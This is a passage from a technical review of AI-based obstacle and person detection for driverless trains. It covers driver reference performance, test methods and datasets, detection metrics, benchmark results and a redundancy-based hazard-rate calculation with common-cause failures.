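Tagiew and Balaji used accident records from an undisclosed European region between January 2022 and January 2024 to estimate how many collisions drivers can avoid. Their estimate was about 28 per cent in good visibility (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 16 to 40 per cent) and about 12 per cent across all conditions. Accident records leave out most near misses, which is one reason Cogan and colleagues don't think the records alone can describe a driver's performance. Still, the estimate suggests that most collisions with obstacles happen whether or not the driver is paying attention.

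### What "as good as a driver" means at different speeds

If a train's brakes act the instant the driver sees a person, and slow it by 0.7 metres per second every second (gentler than the round figure of 1 for firm braking), a train travelling at *v* metres per second stops in *v*²/1.4 metres. If the person is only *d* metres away, less than the stopping distance, and stays put, the train reaches them at √(*v*² − 1.4*d*) metres per second.

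| Speed | Stopping distance | Person seen at 240 m (day) | Person seen at 60 m (night) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 88 m | Train stops in time | Hit at 23 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 550 m | Hit at 75 km/h | Hit at 94 km/h |
| 160 km/h | 1,410 m | Hit at 146 km/h | Hit at 157 km/h |

Real trains do worse than this, because both driver and brakes take time to respond. Even without these delays, a driver who first sees somebody 240 metres away can stop only from about 66 km/h or less. At 60 metres the limit is about 33 km/h, so at night even a train at 40 km/h may not stop in time.

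At 40 km/h in daylight, matching a human driver means stopping before reaching a person on the track, so failing to detect someone removes real protection. At 160 km/h, it mostly means sounding the horn, because braking barely changes the outcome for someone who stays on the track. A person 240 metres away has a little over five seconds to get clear, and one 60 metres away has less than a second and a half. A target for fast trains should therefore include how quickly the system gives a warning, as well as when it starts to brake.

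The choice of reference matters so much to developers because it determines how far a detector must see. If a train always had to be able to stop for a person, a detector for 160 km/h would have to recognise one about 1.4 kilometres away, even on curves, which no driver can do. With the driver as reference, a daytime range of about 240 metres might be enough. This is legally sound, since society already accepts the risk with drivers on board. However, a train that meets this specification could still hit someone at 146 km/h, and the public may be less forgiving of a machine than of a driver.

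A single distance is not enough to define the target. A median of 240 metres means that half the sightings came at shorter distances, and a detector could have the same median yet miss one person in fifty altogether. The target needs a miss rate at each distance, which the driver data don't yet supply. It also needs separate values for day, night and bad weather. Otherwise a detector could meet the target by outperforming drivers at night while performing worse than them by day, putting people who cross in daylight at greater risk.

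Tagiew and Balaji hope the measurements will contribute to DIN SPEC 91516, a German specification on human performance as a basis for requirements on AI in train operation, and help it become a full standard. They also point out that until developers know the target, they can't work out how many images they need for training and testing, or what those will cost.

### What drivers judge besides the object

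Drivers do more than notice things, but the ATO-Sense task deliberately tested only noticing. In *Beyond object identification*, Müller and Schmidt (2024) investigated what else drivers do. They interviewed 33 German train drivers with between 1 and 45 years of experience, nearly all by video call. Each driver looked at 15 still pictures taken from the train's perspective, including a busy platform, a track worker, a child beside the line and a fallen tree. For each picture, the driver rated the danger from 1 to 10, explained the rating, and described what would make the situation more or less dangerous. The researchers chose stills so that drivers would have to say which movements they wanted to know about.

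They then sorted 11,741 statements into categories. About 40 per cent concerned people. The most common topic in this group was who the people were or how many there were, at 9.6 per cent of all statements. People's state of mind, meaning what they could perceive, knew or intended, was second at 7.1 per cent, followed by where they were (6.9), how they were moving (5.9), their actions (5.2), and physical features such as clothing and posture (4.9).

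The drivers used posture and clothing as clues. Someone with their back to the train might not have noticed it. A track worker who raises a hand has seen the train and will stay clear. Some drivers thought a person wearing a hood in bright sunshine might be suicidal. One picture showed an empty pram on the track with nobody in sight, and several drivers expected a parent to come running after it.

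Simple rules based on the object's class and position failed repeatedly. The picture of the platform showed more people than any other but received the lowest average danger rating, 1.9, while the picture of one person walking between the rails got 7.9. Some drivers worried less about a car standing on a level crossing than about one still approaching, because they expected the first to be gone when the train arrived. With inanimate obstacles, drivers mostly talked about what the object was, where it lay and how big it was. Müller and Schmidt accept that an AI system could in principle use such information, but their objection concerns people.

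If drivers really work this way, a detector that matches their horn times in ATO-Sense is matching them at a task they never do in service. It might sound the horn at the right moment for a man on the track but do nothing about a drunk man swaying on the platform edge. Or it might brake for every passenger on the platform, which a driver would not do.

The interviews are weaker evidence about how much these judgements matter. Müller and Schmidt point out that a frequent remark isn't necessarily an important one, because a driver may mention where a person is standing only to make clear which person he means. What a driver says about a still picture may also differ from what he does at 160 km/h. Drivers sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same clue, and nobody has established that their guesses about people's states of mind predict collisions. The study doesn't come from opponents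 of using drivers as the reference, since DZSF funded both it and ATO-Sense.

### What railway professionals say about the job

Hunter and colleagues interviewed eight British railway professionals recruited through the train drivers' union ASLEF. The group included current and former drivers, two people who had also designed routes, and union safety staff. The interviews can reveal driver functions that an outsider might overlook, though eight people recruited through a union with an interest in keeping drivers can't represent the views of the whole industry.

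One such item is route knowledge. Two of the safety staff explained that a car driver can react to signals as they come, while a train driver has to know the signals, level crossings and station entry speeds kilometres in advance. Learning a new route takes weeks or sometimes months of riding in the cab, followed by an exam. According to Hunter and colleagues, drivers typically need 13 to 18 months to learn their first route. Müller and Schmidt's drivers also used this kind of knowledge to judge obstacles. They weren't alarmed by a leaning tree, for example, if it had leaned that way for months.

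Some of this could be built into software. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025), a later paper from Hunter's group, argues for developing automated driving separately for each route, much as drivers have to learn each one. A digital map can record the position of every level crossing, but it is harder to give the software local knowledge, such as the fact that people cross the line in summer to reach a certain lake.

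The professionals had little wish to remove drivers and didn't think the railway was ready for it. They welcomed technology that would help drivers, for example with reading signs and signals. They also tended to describe safety as the work of the whole railway, including signallers, guards and maintenance workers. The researchers discuss the 2020 derailment near Stonehaven in Scotland, where a train ran into debris washed onto the track. They doubt that anyone in the cab could have spotted the debris early enough, and note that the drainage system's design did not follow the code.

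This complicates the argument that drivers have proved acceptably safe in use, because those drivers get warnings from signallers and work on lines that other people inspect. Their safety record applies to a detector as good as a driver's eyes only if the warnings still reach the train and something acts on them.

### Matching some functions and replacing others

Tagiew and Balaji answer much of this. The technical system takes over only some of the driver's functions, so the comparison need only cover those. Point 2.4.1 lets a reference system cover "one, several or all" of the hazards. They describe a current consensus that the central functions in watching the track are detecting and classifying objects. Another part of the system can take over the driver's other functions, or the proposer can deal with them by another method.

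This answer is convincing for a fallen tree or a man already inside the train's profile, because the train should warn and brake whatever the man is thinking. It is less convincing for people who are about to enter the profile, because the driver's reading of the situation may be the only thing that triggers an early horn. A developer can replace part of that judgement with cruder rules, as AutomatedTrain did by making the train sound its horn and brake for anyone moving towards the track. The operator can also reduce speed past platforms or put up fences. Each measure causes false alarms, lengthens journeys or costs money, and a comparison limited to detection would leave out these effects.

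Dividing the driver's job into functions is therefore legitimate, provided that the proposer accounts for the functions the detector doesn't take over. For example, the proposer should state who or what will notice a person swaying on the platform, and how well. Nobody has yet measured how often drivers prevent a collision by sounding the horn at someone who hasn't stepped onto the track. If they rarely do, a detector that matches their detection performance comes close to matching them overall, but if they often do, it could pass every comparison with the ATO-Sense data and still leave the line more dangerous than before.

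## Testing the detector on railway images

A target such as "report a person 240 metres ahead by day" is useful only if testers can check whether a detector meets it. They run the detector on images in which people have already marked every person and obstacle, then count what it finds and misses.

Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach (2024), in *Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb (KI-LOK)*, the final report of their part of a German research project, summarise a test method that Roßbach and three colleagues published the same year. It has four parts:

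1. Describe the operational design domain (ODD) in a formal vocabulary of tracks, weather, objects and the relations between them.
2. Generate test cases from this description, using a 3D simulation that varies the track, the weather and the objects.
3. Evaluate the detector by itself and then as part of the whole train control system, and look for inputs that make it fail.
4. Monitor the detector in operation with software that checks its output.

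If the detector isn't safe enough, the developer narrows the ODD or improves the detector with more data, then tests again. This process produces an estimate of how often the detector will fail in service, which holds only if the test data represent real operation.

The project also considered mathematical proof, which railway engineers already use for signalling software. But nobody can define mathematically what a person on the track looks like, so the researchers relied on tests for the detector and used proof only for the surrounding software that decides when to brake.

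### From operating conditions to test cases

For a regional line, the ODD might include speeds up to 100 km/h, daylight and dusk, and rain but not snow. In partition testing, a tester divides each condition into ranges and chooses test cases from each range. A summary of the same project, *KI-LOK*, reports that the partners chose this approach. They also considered measuring how much of the neural network a set of tests exercises, but this did not prove effective.

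Five speeds, four kinds of weather, four levels of light, five distances, six postures and ten kinds of clothing already make 24,000 test cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes describing the ODD in terms of probabilities, so that one condition can depend on another. The paper's example is that nobody expects skiers in a hot, dry region. This helps testers leave out absurd cases, but they should still test unlikely ones. A person crouching in fog is rare, but a detector might miss them, so it makes sense to test this case more often than it occurs and give it less weight in the final estimate.

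Developers can use simulation to test a detector on scenes they can't film. *Towards Virtual Testing of Perception in the Railway Domain* proposes a framework that bases its simulated scenarios on real sensor data. Spenneberg (2024) describes test environments that Digitale Schiene Deutschland is trying out in AutomatedTrain to reduce slow and expensive field tests. It is still unclear whether a detector that finds simulated people will also find real ones.

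### What the open datasets show

Developers also need real images. *RailGoerl24* (2025) expects them to build person detection for GoA3 and above by applying machine learning to shared datasets. Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026), in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*, survey the public ones. Four of them matter most here:

| Dataset | Size | Content | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
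| RailSem19 | 8,500 images from 530 videos | Many places and conditions, seen from the cab | Few labelled objects apart from rails |
| OSDaR23 | 1,534 time steps in 45 sequences | Colour and infrared cameras, lidar, radar; stations and staged dangerous situations | No rural lines; few sequences |
| RailGoerl24 | 12,205 images | Staged dangerous situations with people and bicycles | A single location |
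| OSDaR26 | 15,646 time steps | Similar to OSDaR23, with more and longer sequences and rural lines | Many near-identical successive images |

None of these sizes shows how many people are on the track. Bätz and colleagues selected 2,500 images for their own benchmark from OSDaR23, OSDaR26, unpublished recordings and online videos. They counted 8,785 labelled people, with up to 71 in one image, but did not report how many were in the train's path. Most were probably on platforms or beside the line, because people rarely stand in front of a moving train. For images of people in front of trains, developers depend largely on staged scenes, whose participants know what is going to happen.

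RailGoerl24's 12,205 images also provide far fewer than 12,205 independent tests. Successive images show the same person moments apart, and a detector that finds the person in one will probably do so in the next. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of separate encounters and how much they differ. A good result at one test site is weak evidence that the detector would find a child on a rural line at dusk, and even a perfect score on a few hundred encounters would fall far short of demonstrating a hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

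The labels can distort the result too. For RAIL-BENCH, annotators could mark an object "ignore" if they were unsure what it was. Benchmarks normally leave such objects out of the score, so a dim shape that even a human can't identify may never count as a miss. Another dataset, RAWPED, has 22,302 images with labelled people, but Bätz and colleagues found the labels incomplete in all 135 scenes. The test would not count a miss if a detector overlooked an unlabelled person, but it would count a false alarm if the detector found them.

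### Precision, recall and average precision

*Precision* is the share of the detector's reports that are correct. *Recall* is the share of the people present that it finds, so the miss rate is one minus the recall. Suppose the test images contain four people and the detector returns five boxes, listed here from the highest score to the lowest:

| Score | What is in the box | Precision so far | Recall so far |
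|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Person | 1/1 = 100% | 1/4 = 25% |
| 0.91 | Person | 2/2 = 100% | 2/4 = 50% |
| 0.74 | Signal post | 2/3 = 67% | 2/4 = 50% |
| 0.62 | Person | 3/4 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% |
| 0.35 | Bush | 3/5 = 60% | 3/4 = 75% |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector keeps the first four boxes, and precision and recall are both 75 per cent. With a threshold of 0.7, it misses the third person, and recall falls to 50 per cent.

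*Average precision* (AP) combines all thresholds in one number. The simplest way to calculate it is to take the precision at the point where the detector finds each person, count zero for anyone it never finds, and average the results. Here that gives (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or about 0.69. Benchmarks usually multiply AP by 100 and, when there are several classes of object, average it across them to get the mean average precision (mAP).

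The test software also needs a rule for whether a box is in the right place. It divides the area shared by the detector's box and the labelled box by the total area the two boxes cover. A common minimum for this ratio, the intersection over union (IoU), is 0.5. If a distant person fills a box 10 pixels wide and 30 high, and the detector's box is 4 pixels too far to the left, the IoU is only 0.43. The test then records a miss and a false alarm, although the error is only about 20 centimetres for someone half a metre wide. The same 4-pixel error for a nearby person 100 pixels wide gives an IoU of 0.92.

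In *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric*, Tagiew (2023) warns that IoU could mislead developers because it measures overlap in a flat image. On a curve, a small error in distance can determine whether an object is judged to be inside the train's profile, yet may barely change the IoU.

### The first scores on RAIL-BENCH

RAIL-BENCH has five tasks: finding rails, finding objects, marking vegetation, tracking objects across images, and estimating the train's own movement from a single camera. For the object task, Bätz and colleagues provide 1,500 training images, 500 validation images and 500 test images. The sets come from different places, so a detector can't score well just by memorizing locations. The researchers keep the test labels private, and developers upload their results for automatic scoring on a public scoreboard.

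Two of the detectors tested, YOLO11L and DINO-DETR, were first trained on COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs. The table gives their average precision (AP) at an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5 before and after further training on railway images.

| Class | YOLO11L before | YOLO11L after | DINO-DETR before | DINO-DETR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 45.4 | 58.7 | 54.5 | 71.2 |
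| Road vehicle | 26.9 | 32.0 | 31.5 | 45.5 |
| Bicycle | 6.9 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 15.3 |
| Overhead-line pole | 0.0 | 39.9 | 0.0 | 51.7 |

Training on railway images clearly helps the detector, even with people, who appear in many ordinary photographs. AP depends on false alarms and on how well the boxes fit, as well as on missed detections, so an AP of 71.2 doesn't mean that the detector misses 29 per cent of people. These are baseline results from single images, without lidar or radar.

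Averaging over classes makes it harder to see which ones improved. DINO-DETR's mean score over all seven classes rises from about 21 to 41 with railway training. Overhead-line poles account for about 7 of those 20 points and people for about 2. A developer could report that its detector's average score had nearly doubled, even though much of the gain came from finding poles.

The retrained DINO-DETR also does worse on objects that are small or partly hidden. On a stricter average over several IoU thresholds, it scores 39.6 for easy objects and 20.8 at the hardest level. The difficulty levels take into account an object's size and how much of it is hidden behind something else.

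The network YOLinO scores 59.2 for rail detection on a measure that gives credit for short, correctly placed pieces of rail, but only 21.5 on one that compares complete lines. Identifying which track a train is on requires the complete lines.

### How a good average can hide dangerous misses

DeepLabV3+, a network that assigns each pixel to a class, reached an IoU of 84.7 for vegetation after training on RailSem19, but only 16.7 between the rails, where a plant might obstruct the train. RailSem19 doesn't label plants on the track as vegetation, so the network learned not to either. Training on RAIL-BENCH's own labels raised the figures to 90.0 overall and 60.3 between the rails, although the second comes from only 65 test images.

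Much the same can happen with people at different distances. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 people, 900 of them within 200 metres and 100 farther away. A detector that finds everyone in the near group and half of the far group has a recall of 95 per cent. But a train travelling at 70 km/h and decelerating at 1 metre per second squared needs about 190 metres to stop, even if the brakes act at once. It can reliably stop only for people in the far group, and the detector misses half of them.

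The danger from a recall of 95 per cent also depends on how the misses are spread. If 100 people each appear in 100 successive images as a train approaches, the detector might miss each person in five scattered images, which hardly matters because it finds them again a tenth of a second later. Or it might miss five people in all 100 images, and the train would hit any of them who were on the track and didn't move. Misses on successive images are often related because posture, clothing and light change little, so testers have to count misses over whole approaches.

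Precision is also misleading, because RAIL-BENCH has 3.5 people per image, while an ordinary journey has almost none on the track. A detector that found all of those people and raised one false alarm per 1,000 images would have a precision of 99.97 per cent. If it processed ten images a second on an empty line, it would raise 36 false alarms an hour.

### Tagiew's horn and brake metric

Tagiew proposes two measures that relate more directly to running a train. The first is the distance by which the detector has found a given percentage of obstacles. A 95 per cent distance of 200 metres means that it found 95 per cent of them at 200 metres or farther away. An obstacle detected only on contact counts as missed. The second is the number of false alarms per hour. Lowering the detector's threshold usually increases both, so a developer should plot one against the other across the full range of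 thresholds.

Different points on the curve may suit the horn and the brakes. Tagiew cites a limit of one false emergency stop per 10,000 hours, from an earlier German project, KOMPAS. For the horn, he suggests one false alarm per 100 hours, since an unnecessary signal annoys the neighbours but doesn't block the line. With 200 trains running 15 hours a day, these rates would mean a false emergency stop about every three days and 30 false horn signals a day. At ten images a second, the braking limit allows one false stop in 360 million images.

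The required detection distance depends on the ODD. At 130 km/h, a train braking at 1 metre per second squared needs 652 metres to stop before reaching a car stranded on the track. Tagiew assumes that the car's driver can hear the horn only within 350 metres, so detecting the car from farther away doesn't make the horn more effective. If curves limit the view to 600 metres, requiring a longer detection range has no benefit.

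Tagiew rejects a simple miss rate because even late braking can reduce the harm. He also regards avoiding false stops as the primary goal and earlier detection as the secondary one. His point about late braking is persuasive, but the metric can hide the cases that matter for safety. If the 95 per cent distance is 200 metres, the detector might find the other 5 per cent of obstacles at 190 metres or never. Developers should therefore also give the distances for 99 per cent and above, and the share of obstacles that the detector never finds. Tagiew illustrates the metric only with two hypothetical systems, whose curves he drew by intuition.

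The open datasets are too small to estimate these numbers with confidence. At ten time steps a second, all of OSDaR26 would last about 26 minutes, while the braking limit concerns events thousands of hours apart. Operators can record many hours of empty track in the background on ordinary trains, as the Stuttgart test train does, though somebody must check whether each alarm was false. They can't gather encounters with people on the track in the same way.

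### Models that judge the threat

Müller and Schmidt's interviews showed that drivers also judge whether a person is likely to step onto the track. Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether vision-language models, which take images and a question and reply in words, can make similar judgments.

*CogRail* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 842 images with 2,150 marked objects, including cows and vehicles pasted into railway scenes. For each object, a model chooses one of three answers about its position, its movement and the threat it poses. A program compares the threat answers with experts' labels, so the score measures agreement with those experts. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can find people, because a box already marks each object.

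Without railway training, five models averaged between 30 and 48 per cent correct over the three tasks, where blind guessing would get about 33 per cent. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 52 per cent on the threat task, but in one set-up it recognised 8 per cent of the serious threats. After joint training on all three tasks it recognised 74 per cent, though about half of its "serious threat" answers were wrong. The 8 and 74 per cent figures match 2 of 25 objects and 14 of 19, so the two scores apparently come from different test objects and the size of the improvement is uncertain. Even a perfect score would not show whether the experts' labels predict collisions.

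*RailVQA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also relies on AI for much of the marking. The benchmark has 20,000 questions on still images and 1,168 on video clips. The model Qwen-VL-Max wrote the questions and reference answers. People reviewed all the video questions and 1,000 of the image questions, of which more than 95 per cent passed. Another model, Qwen3-Max, scored the tested models' reasoning on 12 criteria, such as risk assessment and invented details.

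The researchers' own system adds a small detector and a written log of how objects move. On video, it raised Qwen3-VL's overall reasoning score from 71.0 to 76.6, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose only from 84.4 to 84.9 per cent. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from answers scored by a model in the same Qwen family, and a Qwen model also generated the questions. InternVL3.5, which is from a different family, improved on both measures, with accuracy rising from 67.2 to 75.4 per cent, so the log probably does help. All the video clips come from RailGoerl24, which was filmed at a single location. The still-image results have another weakness, because the small detector was trained on RailSem19, and all 8,500 of that dataset's images are in the benchmark.

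Zhang and colleagues justify the AI judge by citing studies in which such judges agreed well with human experts on language tasks. Those studies don't show that the judge would agree with a train driver about a person beside the track.

### Checking the output and testing again

The fourth part of Roßbach's method is a monitor that checks the detector's output while the train is running. Leuschel and colleagues tried this with shunting signs. A neural network reported a sign, and a conventional image-processing program then checked its shape. In simulation, the checker filtered out nearly all the false stop signals, which had made it almost impossible for the locomotive to keep moving. It also rejected some real signs, mainly those very small or off-centre in the box. The researchers see little prospect of extending this check to other kinds of object.

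Such a checker examines only what the network reports, so it can't detect anything the network misses. Missed signs have a simple remedy, because a map can record where signs stand and the locomotive can stop if it fails to recognise one where it should be. This remedy doesn't work for people, since a map can't record where someone will step onto the track.

If a detector still misses too many people, the developer can add training data or narrow the ODD. If the ODD excludes fog, for example, the developer doesn't have to show that the detector works in fog, but the train needs a reliable way to recognise fog, and the operator needs a plan for running the service when it occurs.

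## Combining sensors and calculating the hazard rate

Image tests measure the percentage of obstacles a detector misses, while railway safety targets are set in dangerous failures per hour. To convert between them, a developer must estimate how often the train meets something it must detect. If a detector misses 1 per cent of obstacles and its train meets two in every 24 hours of running, it misses one about every 1,200 hours. That is a hazard rate of roughly 8 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than 8,000 times the EU's target of 10⁻⁷ for failures that typically kill very few people. Few developers aim for much more than 99 per cent accuracy. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 80 to 99 per cent as the typical range for AI models.

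Engineers often deal with unreliable parts by combining several, so that a dangerous failure happens only if they all fail at once. Researchers at the University of Bremen and the Technical University of Denmark calculated what this would take for slow GoA4 freight trains on open lines. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska published the first version in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (June 2023), and Peleska, Brüning and colleagues revised it in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (December 2023). They conclude that a detector using only cameras could meet the target, but only if the cameras and their software tend to miss different obstacles.

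### A module with two channels

The basic unit of the design is a module with two detection channels. Each channel has its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring, and the channels exchange no data. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing without machine learning, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes. The design also allows two neural networks with different training.

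Both channels report to a voter, a component that compares their results and chooses the safer one:

- If either channel reports an obstacle, the voter passes on "obstacle present".
- If both report an obstacle but at different distances, the voter uses the shorter distance.
- If the channels keep disagreeing, or a camera reports that its picture is unusable, the voter signals a fault.

The module misses a person only if both channels miss them or the voter fails. However, a false alarm from either channel is enough to make the train react.

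### The five steps of the risk assessment

The hazard in this assessment is that the detector reports "no obstacle" when there is one. The authors accept a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which corresponds to level 3 of the four safety integrity levels that railway standards use to grade safety functions. For comparison, the doors of the Copenhagen Metro are at level 3 and its speed control is at level 4, the strictest. The authors chose level 3 because a freight train that hits something endangers fewer people than a passenger train does. They would carry dangerous goods only with a driver on board. The railway standards don't yet set a rate for GoA3 or GoA4, but the authors expect that future editions will not be stricter.

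The first step is to list the ways the system can fail, using a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the hazard and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The hazard can occur if the channels disagree and the voter handles this wrongly, or if both channels fail at once. The analysis is based on the assumption that development to level 4 has removed ordinary design and programming errors. This leaves random hardware faults and obstacles that the software fails to recognise.

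The second step is to measure how often each channel misses. Counting misses on random images takes too long when misses are rare. Gleirscher and colleagues cite an estimate that testers would need about 10¹³ images to confirm an error probability of 10⁻¹². They propose instead grouping images that the network treats alike into classes, then drawing test images until every class has appeared.

The mathematics comes from the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to get every card in a set. With ten equally common cards, the average is about 29 packets. If one card appears only once in 1,000 packets, finding it takes 1,000 packets on average. A type of obstacle that the network can't recognise is like a rare card that nobody knows exists. The testers assume that one exists, give it a probability of appearing in an image, and calculate how many images they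 must draw for it to appear almost certainly. If it doesn't appear, they can conclude with a stated confidence that no such type exists, or that it is rarer than they assumed.

Peleska and colleagues have tried their method for finding the classes only on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, because they knew of no public collection of railway obstacle images. *RailGoerl24* has since provided one.

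**Step 3: check that the channels are independent.** For each test image, a program identifies the pixels that led each channel to its result. A standard statistical test, the chi-squared test, then checks whether the two channels' pixel patterns are related. If they are, the developer retrains the network on other images or changes its structure.

**Step 4: calculate the hazard rate of one module.** The authors use a Markov model, which consists of possible states and the rates at which the system moves between them, to follow the data from the cameras to the voter. In their example, each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles, and an obstacle or an unusable picture occurs twice in 24 hours. The 4 per cent is an assumption, though published results at the time suggested that neither type of channel did better than 2 per cent. Hardware and voter faults hardly affect the result, so a module's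 miss rate is close to 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.0016. Multiplied by 2/24 occurrences per hour, this gives a hazard rate of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. (The June version gave 6 × 10⁻⁵, an arithmetic slip that the December report corrected.)

**Step 5** combines three modules that have different training and recognition software. A further voter stops the train unless all three agree, so an obstacle goes unreported only if all three miss it. The hazard rate is then 2/24 × 0.0016³, or about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

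| Design | Hazard rate per hour | For 200 trains running 15 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| One module | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | One miss every 2.5 days |
| Two modules | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | One miss in about 4 years |
| Three modules | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | One miss in about 2,700 years |
| Accepted rate | 10⁻⁷ | One miss in about 9 years |

Two modules fall just short of the target, while three beat it by a factor of almost 300. With three modules, each channel could miss 10 per cent of obstacles and the hazard rate would still be about 8 × 10⁻⁸. An error in the 4 per cent figure therefore matters much less than an error in the assumption that permits the multiplication.

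It is also unclear what the 4 per cent refers to. The model treats each obstacle as a single request to the detector, but a train takes many images of an obstacle as it approaches, and published error rates are often per image. The model doesn't specify a distance either, although a channel may miss far more people at 500 metres than at 100.

The calculation leaves out false alarms, although any one of the six channels can now stop the train. Peleska and colleagues suggest reducing needless stops by letting two modules out of three decide, once the channels have improved. By the same calculation, each channel could then miss at most about 2.5 per cent of obstacles.

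### How many tests the figures need

If a detector misses each obstacle with probability *p*, its chance of detecting all the obstacles in *n* independent encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. After *n* encounters without a miss, a tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

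To show that a detector misses fewer than one obstacle in a thousand, a developer needs 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. For one in a million, it takes 3 million. A single miss raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of encounters, so the developer would need about 4,700 encounters to support the claim of one in a thousand. A detector whose true miss rate is exactly one in a thousand has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a miss, so in practice it has to be a good deal better than the claim.

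The rule also applies to hours. To demonstrate a hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ directly, an operator would need 30 million hours without a miss, or 2.5 million encounters at two every 24 hours. A fleet of 200 trains would take about 27 years to run those hours. Testing one module is far easier, because fewer than 1,900 encounters without a miss would support the figure of 0.0016. If the developer can test three modules separately and multiply the results, a few thousand encounters can replace decades of trials.

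Berk et al. (2018) call the impossibly large test effort for automated driving the "approval trap", and also use redundant sensors to escape it. They estimate each sensor's error rate by comparing the sensors with one another, without correct labels, but leave the dependence between the sensors' errors for later work. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining several 3/*n* bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5 per cent implies. The extra caution is welcome in a safety calculation, but it doesn't protect against misses that share a cause.

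### Why video frames are not separate trials

Successive images of one person are closely related, so each adds little evidence. A camera taking ten images a second records 3,000 in five minutes, but they count as close to a single trial in the 3/*n* rule.

The same problem affects a more varied test. Suppose it contains 100 images of each of 30 people, and results for the same person have a correlation of 0.9. A standard correction divides the 3,000 images by 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 33 independent trials. If the detector misses nobody, the tester can claim a miss rate below about 1 in 11. Treating every image as an independent trial would give 1 in 1,000. Even different people aren't fully independent trials if they wear similar clothes in the same place.

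*The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for automated cars, shows why a developer can't convert an error rate per image directly into a hazard rate. A car that repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle may calculate the wrong speed for it and turn left in front of it. The detector works on one image at a time, but this danger comes from a sequence of errors, so the safety case needs a formula that links the two rates. The formula may change with the conditions. In thick fog, for example, one miss makes another much more likely.

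### When misses share a cause

Suppose two channels each miss one person in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as fog. These shared misses alone occur in 0.05 × 1/1,000 of encounters, or 50 in a million. The pair then misses people about 50 times as often as it would if the misses were independent. Adding a third channel that fails in the same fog would not reduce the shared misses.

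The effect on the Bremen design is larger because its calculation multiplies more miss probabilities together. If 5 per cent of each module's misses have a cause that makes all three modules miss, the hazard rate is at least 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is about 67 times the accepted rate, and the 200-train fleet would have a miss about every 50 days instead of every 2,700 years. To meet the accepted rate, fewer than about one in 1,300 of a module's misses can have such a shared cause.

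To demonstrate this by counting, testers would have to collect about 4,000 misses by one module and find that the others had not missed the same obstacles. At a miss rate of 0.0016, that would take 2.5 million encounters, as many as it would take to demonstrate the whole detector's hazard rate directly. So test results alone can't justify the shortcut. The developer also needs good reasons to believe that the modules fail in different situations, based on how their sensors and software work.

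#### How the authors deal with fog

Gleirscher and colleagues regard bad weather as the one unavoidable cause of failure that the two channels share, so they rely on the cameras to recognise it. In fog, successive images look the same and show no discernible shapes, while snow or a sandstorm looks like random noise. They expect at least one channel to notice this and report a fault, which leads to an emergency stop. They then leave weather out when assessing whether the channels are independent, and consider only how the two interpret usable images.

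This is reasonable for fog so dense that the picture is blank. But lighter fog could hide a person 300 metres away while leaving the nearby track and masts visible. The images would still contain shapes and change as the train moved, so neither channel would necessarily report a fault. Stopping on foggy days also has drawbacks. Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska, in *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, the 2022 report that introduced the overall design, expect the train to run autonomously in any weather. If it loses a vital function, a remote operator takes over or a driver has to go out to the train.

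The same report gives another example of a shared cause. A low sun in line with the rails can overload a camera. All the cameras on the front of a train face roughly the same way, so the sun could affect all six channels at once.

#### Testing for independence

The pixel comparison in step 3 doesn't settle the question. Two channels that correctly detect a man should both rely on the pixels that show him, so their patterns should be related when both work well. Unrelated patterns wouldn't prove much either, because two channels that process the image differently could still both miss someone in dark clothes against a dark embankment.

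Counting how often both channels miss the same person would be more informative. If each misses 4 per cent independently, testers should find about 16 joint misses in 10,000 encounters. A much higher number would indicate a shared cause. This test is practical for two channels, but joint misses by all three modules would be too rare to count.

There is some evidence that neural networks fail together. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) examines simple networks that process data from the same sensor, and finds that the low correlation redundancy requires does not generally hold. This is a problem for the option of using two networks with different training. It also casts doubt on the three modules, whose networks process images of the same scene from similar cameras.

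#### Mixing different kinds of sensor

Haxthausen and colleagues recommend combining cameras with radar, lidar and infrared, because sensors that use different wavelengths or physical principles are less likely to fail at the same time. According to the 2023 papers, other sensors should reduce the hazard rate further, although the papers' figures cover only cameras.

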